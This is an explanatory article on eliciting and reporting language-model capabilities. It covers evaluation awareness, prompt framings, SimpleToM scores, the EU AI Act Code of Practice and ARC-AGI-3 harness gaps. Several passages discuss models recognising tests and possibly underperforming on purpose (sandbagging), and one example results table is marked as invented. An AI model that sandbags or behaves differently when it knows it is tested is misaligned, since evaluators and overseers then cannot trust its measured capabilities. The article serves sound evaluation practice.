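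Other results suggest a smaller effect. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and found 53 percent fewer serious problems with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57 percent, so Astra's advantage didn't come from the runs in which it mentioned being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) also cites a 2026 paper by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff whose title includes the claim that evaluation awareness "has limited effect on behaviour".

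A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by the activations of all six open models they studied, yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign that it had noticed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) warns, however, that what looks like awareness in the activations may be sensitivity to the format of benchmark questions.

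There is very little direct evidence on how telling a model it is being tested affects its capability scores. An experiment could run an ordinary benchmark with and without the sentence "this is a test" and compare the accuracy, but there seems to be no published result of this kind for a current frontier model. Kimi's results provide a hint. The model underperformed on none of the plain data-analysis questions, although it may well have recognized them as a test because they came from a published benchmark.

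Recognition can also raise a score. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's result on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 86.81 to 86.57 percent after identifying solutions it hadn't intended to allow. The correction links to a post about evaluation awareness. The 0.24-point change is tiny and provides little evidence about other benchmarks, where the model can't look anything up.

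### Comparing three descriptions of the same questions

A tester can measure the effect of an alarming name by giving a model the same harmless questions under three descriptions:

- Neutral: "These questions test how you answer questions about short stories."
- Accurate: "These questions test how well you can tell what people know."
- Alarming: "These questions test how well you could manipulate people."

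All three prompts tell the model it is being tested, so being told this can't explain a difference in scores between them. None mentions a consequence of scoring high or low. Adding one would be a separate change that needs its own comparison. The questions are harmless, so the model has no good reason to refuse them.

Each question should start a new conversation, or the model will see more than one description. The set should contain equal numbers of false-belief and true-belief stories. For each description, the tester records how many questions the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or refused to answer.

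These results for two models and 1,000 questions are invented:

| | Neutral | Accurate | Alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: correct / wrong / refused | 700 / 290 / 10 | 820 / 170 / 10 | 600 / 150 / 250 |
| Model A: accuracy, refusals counted as errors | 70.0% | 82.0% | 60.0% |
| Model A: accuracy on answered questions | 70.7% | 82.8% | 80.0% |
| Model B: correct / wrong / refused | 700 / 290 / 10 | 820 / 170 / 10 | 600 / 390 / 10 |
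| Model B: accuracy, refusals counted as errors | 70.0% | 82.0% | 60.0% |
| Model B: accuracy on answered questions | 70.7% | 82.8% | 60.6% |

When refusals count as errors, both models score 12 points higher with the accurate description than with the neutral one, and 10 points lower with the alarming one. But under the alarming description, Model A refuses a quarter of the questions and does almost as well on the rest as it does under the accurate description. Model B still answers nearly everything, and makes 100 more mistakes than under the neutral description. Chance can't explain that increase, because McNemar's statistic would be at least 14.

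Model A may have refused the harder questions, which would inflate its 80 percent accuracy on the 750 it answered under the alarming description. To check, the tester can look up its accuracy on those same 750 questions under the accurate description. If it got 615 of them right there, or 82 percent, the alarming description did little besides cause refusals. If it got 690 right, or 92 percent, its accuracy on them fell by 12 points under the alarming description, and leaving out the refused questions hid the drop.

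Model B's mistakes may not be deliberate. The word "manipulate" might lead it to treat everyone in the stories as knowing more than they show, and so to answer as if Mary knows about the mold. In that case, its accuracy should fall on the false-belief stories and stay the same or rise on the true-belief ones. A model that was deliberately underperforming would more likely do worse on both.

The tester can also mix some geography questions into the set. If Model B gets 90 percent of these right under every description, the drop is confined to the subject that the alarming description names, so general distraction doesn't explain it. Model B's reasoning may show whether it deliberately scored low, though a model can omit this from its reasoning. Testing several alarming descriptions would show whether the drop depends on one particular word.

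## Reporting the scores and using them in capability evaluations

These comparisons give a tester several scores for the same model, and which one to use depends on what someone wants to know. Gu and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that works for Matt, a professional athlete who often eats dinner at Bob's Burgers. The assistant has read complaints that a growth hormone got into the restaurant's supplies. If it assumes that Matt knows this too, it will predict that he'll refuse the burger, and it may not warn him before he eats one and fails a blood test. Nobody has told the assistant to consider what Matt knows, so the baseline score is the best guide to how well it will do.

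The baseline score would underestimate how useful the model is to a con artist selling a car with a hidden fault, since he can tell the model that the buyer doesn't know about the fault.

The table applies this to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behavior scores on SimpleToM, given in percent with margins of error at 95 percent confidence from the usual formula.

| What someone wants to know | Prompt | Score | What the score supports |
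|---|---|---|---|
| Does Claude consider what people know when nobody mentions it? | Baseline | 67.0 ± 2.7 | It predicts the wrong action in about one story in three |
| How well does it do for someone who knows that awareness matters? | Awareness hint in the system prompt | 88.9 ± 1.8 | One general sentence cuts the errors to about one story in nine |
| How well could it do with strong help? | Mental-state reminder | 96.9 ± 1.0 | It can do at least this well with its own answer about the key fact in the prompt |

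Adding one sentence removed two-thirds of Claude's errors, so the baseline score doesn't show that Claude is unable to predict behavior in a third of the stories. The baseline also doesn't describe every product built on Claude. If a company puts the awareness hint in its assistant's system prompt, all its customers benefit without knowing about it, and 88.9 percent becomes the better forecast for that assistant. The company should first check that the hint doesn't make the assistant treat well-informed customers as ignorant.

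The 96.9 percent is a lower limit on what Claude could do on these stories, because Gu and colleagues didn't try every way to raise the score, such as fine-tuning. The reminder also gives away part of the solution, which is a good reason not to use this score for Matt's assistant. That help matters much less for the con artist, who already knows that part. When a tester wants to know how much a model could help someone, it's fair to include anything that person would know in the prompt.

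Suppose a company decided to add safeguards to any model that predicts behavior correctly in at least 90 percent of these stories. Claude would score well below that threshold with the baseline prompt and well above it with the reminder. With the hint, its score would be too close to the threshold to tell whether it meets it. The company would also need to specify the prompt for the threshold to mean much.

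### Planning and running the comparison

The tester should therefore write down the question before running anything, in terms as specific as "how often will this assistant wrongly assume that a customer knows about a fault?" NAAIMES (2026), an international network, also puts the objectives of an evaluation before the protocol and the elicitation experiments in its guidance for outside evaluators.

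The next step is to write the instructions, from the vaguest to the most revealing, and note who could realistically supply each one. Anyone can ask what Mary will do next. A developer who has thought about false beliefs can write the awareness hint once for all users. A reminder asks whether Mary is aware of the mold, so only someone who has already identified the mold as the important fact can write it. SimpleToM labels that fact in every story, so its makers could produce reminders automatically, but a long email thread has no such labels.

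Testers should choose and adjust their prompts on a separate set of items, called a development set, to avoid inflating the result. All the SimpleToM stories about one object should go in the same set. Otherwise, a tester could tune a prompt on a story about moldy chips and then test it on a related story about chips with fried rats in them.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has rules for which failures an evaluator may correct and when (METR, 2024). Evaluators can correct spurious failures even during the final test, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the item or by counting the run as a success. In SimpleToM, these would include a correct answer that the scoring program couldn't read. Other failures come from real bottlenecks. METR asks evaluators to make a "good-faith best effort" to reduce these on the development set, but not to "correct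 remaining failures that appear at test time."

Under these rules, a tester may write the awareness hint after watching GPT-4o fail on development stories, but may not add a sentence about what neighbors can see inside toolboxes after GPT-4o fails on the snake story in the final test. Reminders are allowed if the tester produces them the same way for every story, including those the model would have gotten right without them.

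*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes similar practices. The institute's researchers choose an appropriate baseline and a specific type of analysis, run a small pilot study, and guard against test data leaking into their development material. They also share negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Their checklist includes "exhausting prompt techniques that could improve model performance," such as chain of thought. This is compatible with METR's rules as long as the researchers try out the prompts on the development set.

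Comparing two models takes more care, because which one scores higher can depend on the prompt, even when both models get the same help. On SimpleToM's judgment questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84.1 percent with the reminder and GPT-4o scored 42.2. When the models reasoned with the awareness hint instead, GPT-4o led by 86.7 to 77.8.

Using identical prompts therefore doesn't quite mean putting equal effort into each model. A fairer test of what each model can do would give both the same number of candidate prompts, the same development items and the same limit on reasoning, then use the prompt that worked best for each. The best prompt that Gu and colleagues report combined reasoning with both the reminder and the hint. With that prompt, Claude scored 96.5 percent on judgment and GPT-4o scored 94.7 percent, so the large differences had almost disappeared. Someone choosing a model for an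 assistant that will use one fixed prompt should still compare the models with that prompt.

The control prompts, the paraphrases and the true-belief items belong in the final run too, with the instructions they are meant to check. If the tester adds a control a month later, the model may have been updated by then, and a difference between the scores could come from either the control or the update.

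### Keeping the parts of the score separate

An average over different kinds of question can hide most of what a tester has found. Averaged over SimpleToM's three questions, GPT-4o scores 53.5 percent and Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model, scores 54.4. Their scores on awareness questions are also fairly close, at 95.6 and 91.8 percent. But GPT-4o predicts behavior correctly 49.5 percent of the time, and Llama only 22.1. Llama makes up the difference on judgment questions, where it scores 49.3 percent, about what guessing would give, and GPT-4o scores 15.3. The averages don't show that GPT-4o systematically condemns people for what they didn't know, or that Llama is probably guessing.

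Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two things separately: how well a model recognizes a mental state, and how well it applies that knowledge. They define the gap between them as

gap = accuracy on recognition questions − accuracy on application questions

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behavior predictions, the baseline gap is 30.9 points (97.9 − 67.0). If we keep the original recognition score, the awareness hint reduces the gap to 9.0 points and the reminder reduces it to 1.0.

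The gap can't replace the two scores. GPT-3.5's gap of 28.9 points is slightly smaller than Claude's, but only because GPT-3.5 recognizes so little. A gap near zero could mean that a model does both things well or both badly, so Saxena and colleagues report both accuracies alongside the gap. They also advise separating the kinds of application, since the worked example that helped Llama-3.1-8B predict behavior made its judgments worse.

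One recommendation for testers who combine two kinds of help is to compare the result with that of each kind alone. A reminder and training together raised Llama-3.1-8B's overall SimpleToM score by 16.2 points, but the reminder alone raised it by 14.0, so adding training contributed only 2.2 points more.

A full report gives every level of instruction that the tester ran, including those that didn't help. It prints the exact prompts and where they appeared, and it states whether the model could reason first and how the tester scored the answers. Each score needs an interval, and so does each difference between scores. For Claude, the main finding would then fit in a short paragraph:

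With no help, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly predicted a person's next action in 67.0 percent (± 2.7) of 1,147 stories in which the person doesn't know a key fact. Its accuracy was 88.9 percent (± 1.8) when the prompt included a general sentence about awareness, and 96.9 percent (± 1.0) when the prompt included the model's own answer about whether the person knew the fact. The model answered that question correctly in 97.9 percent of the stories. None of the stories had a person who knew the fact, so some of the gain may come from a tendency to answer "unaware."

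The last sentence is the one most likely to go missing when someone copies the numbers into a summary.

### Legal duties and voluntary practice

In the European Union, guidance on elicitation has a legal basis in the AI Act. The Act places obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with additional ones for the most advanced models, which it classes as having "systemic risk." It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out one way to meet the obligations.

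The experts in charge of the part on safety call the Code a "voluntary tool" in a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that doesn't adopt the Code must still obey the Act and "demonstrate compliance through other means," according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The obligations have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later, with powers that include demanding access to a model and recalling it.

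Companies that sign the Code commit to evaluating their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation." Their methods should minimise the risks of sandbagging and of "under-elicitation", which means getting less out of a model than it can do. The Code's examples of elicitation methods include fine-tuning, tools, more computation during the test and prompt engineering. An ability instruction is a simple kind of prompt engineering, so a signatory that tried only the baseline prompt would have trouble showing it had met this commitment.

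The Code also sets two minimum standards for elicitation, which can call for different prompts. Signatories must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk, and must "match the expected use context" of the model. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory has to assess, and predicting what an uninformed person will do is plausibly part of it. A tester would use reminders, reasoning and probably fine-tuning to match a skilled con artist, but would match expected use by running the model with the system prompt and tools of the products it will go into, whether or not they include anything like the awareness hint.

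Evaluators also need enough time and access to do this. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The Code also provides for access to a helpful-only version of the model where one exists, and for engineers who can find and fix bugs or refusals "which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates." Quick automated tests during development don't have to meet these standards, so a company can track a baseline score while it trains a model, but it can't rely on that alone for the full assessment before release.

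Under one provision, a new model can qualify for a lighter assessment if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and part of the evidence is that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. This makes it especially important to know which prompt produced each score. If only the older model got the awareness hint, the new model could easily score lower while being more capable. The comparison works only when both models get the same help, preferably the kind that elicits the most capability from each.

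No such law backs the guidance from METR, Britain's AI Security Institute and NAAIMES. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter point out that the British institute has no regulation to enforce. The institute takes elicitation seriously for a practical reason, citing research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would have. An evaluator who skips elicitation could therefore mistake a strong model for a much weaker one.

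Developers already report some of this work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with the Code's requirements, covering models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It records practices including flexible token limits in hacking tests and the use of "pass@5", which counts a model as successful if at least one of five attempts succeeds, in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

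Counting a task as solved when any one of several attempts succeeds can greatly raise a score. If a model has a 40 percent chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 percent. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker who can check which attempt worked, but it would mislead someone who can try only once. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra handles a similar problem by giving biology scores both with and without credit for refusals.

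All this guidance is meant mainly to prevent underestimates. That makes sense when the danger is that a company will release a model without noticing what it can do. But Matt can learn very little about his assistant from the most heavily elicited score, and a company that publishes only that score could make its customers overconfident. Reporting the baseline as well takes almost no extra work, because the tester already needs it to measure the effect of the elicitation.

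### When working out the goal is part of the test

Sometimes the tester has a good reason to give no ability instruction. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid, and the player isn't told the rules or the aim. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark is meant to test exploring, building a model of how the game works, identifying the goal, and planning how to reach it. A prompt such as "bring each block to the square of the same color" would do much of this work for the model.

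About 500 members of the public set the human baseline, and they also had to work out the games for themselves. This makes the comparison between people and models fairer, and it supports a claim about what a model can do when nobody has explained the situation to it.

Without instructions, though, a low score doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the goal or understood it and planned badly. A tester could find out by rerunning some games on a fresh copy of the model with the goal stated. If the score rose sharply, identifying the goal was the main obstacle. The score without instructions would remain the official result, since it measures what the benchmark was built to test.

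The best-known gap in ARC-AGI-3 scores is between two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test) that differ in what the model can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Neither harness tells Astra the goal of a game, so the gap has nothing to do with instructions of this kind.

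These are Astra's scores, in percent, at each level of reasoning effort. They reflect both whether a model solves the games and how few actions it needs compared with people.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

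The two famous scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. The harness changes the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort and by 45.1 at high effort. Effort matters a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the other one, presumably because a model that keeps its earlier conclusions doesn't need to work them out again before every move.

OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and looked into the cause. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and had the model summarize long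 histories instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. The researchers note that models aren't told how ARC-AGI-3 will score them, so the gain can't come from describing the test more fully.

OpenAI and ARC Prize prefer different conditions for comparing models. OpenAI wants testers to use the settings of its own products, because that is how people will use the model. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is sound for predicting how Astra will perform in those products, and it fits the Code's standard of matching expected use. ARC Prize wants the same simple interface for every company's models, and thinks a future AGI should be able to manage its own notes. Its Standard harness is the right one for measuring how well a model copes with limited memory, though one could object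 that the people in the human baseline didn't forget their reasoning after each move.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate the gap between models. The comparison that spread after Astra's release put its 99.9 percent next to 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, as the technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. Astra is still far ahead on that harness, but by about 55 points rather than 92. TNW admits that its launch coverage made the same mistake. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results for each model and label the conditions. In the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it explains what each harness lets a model keep.
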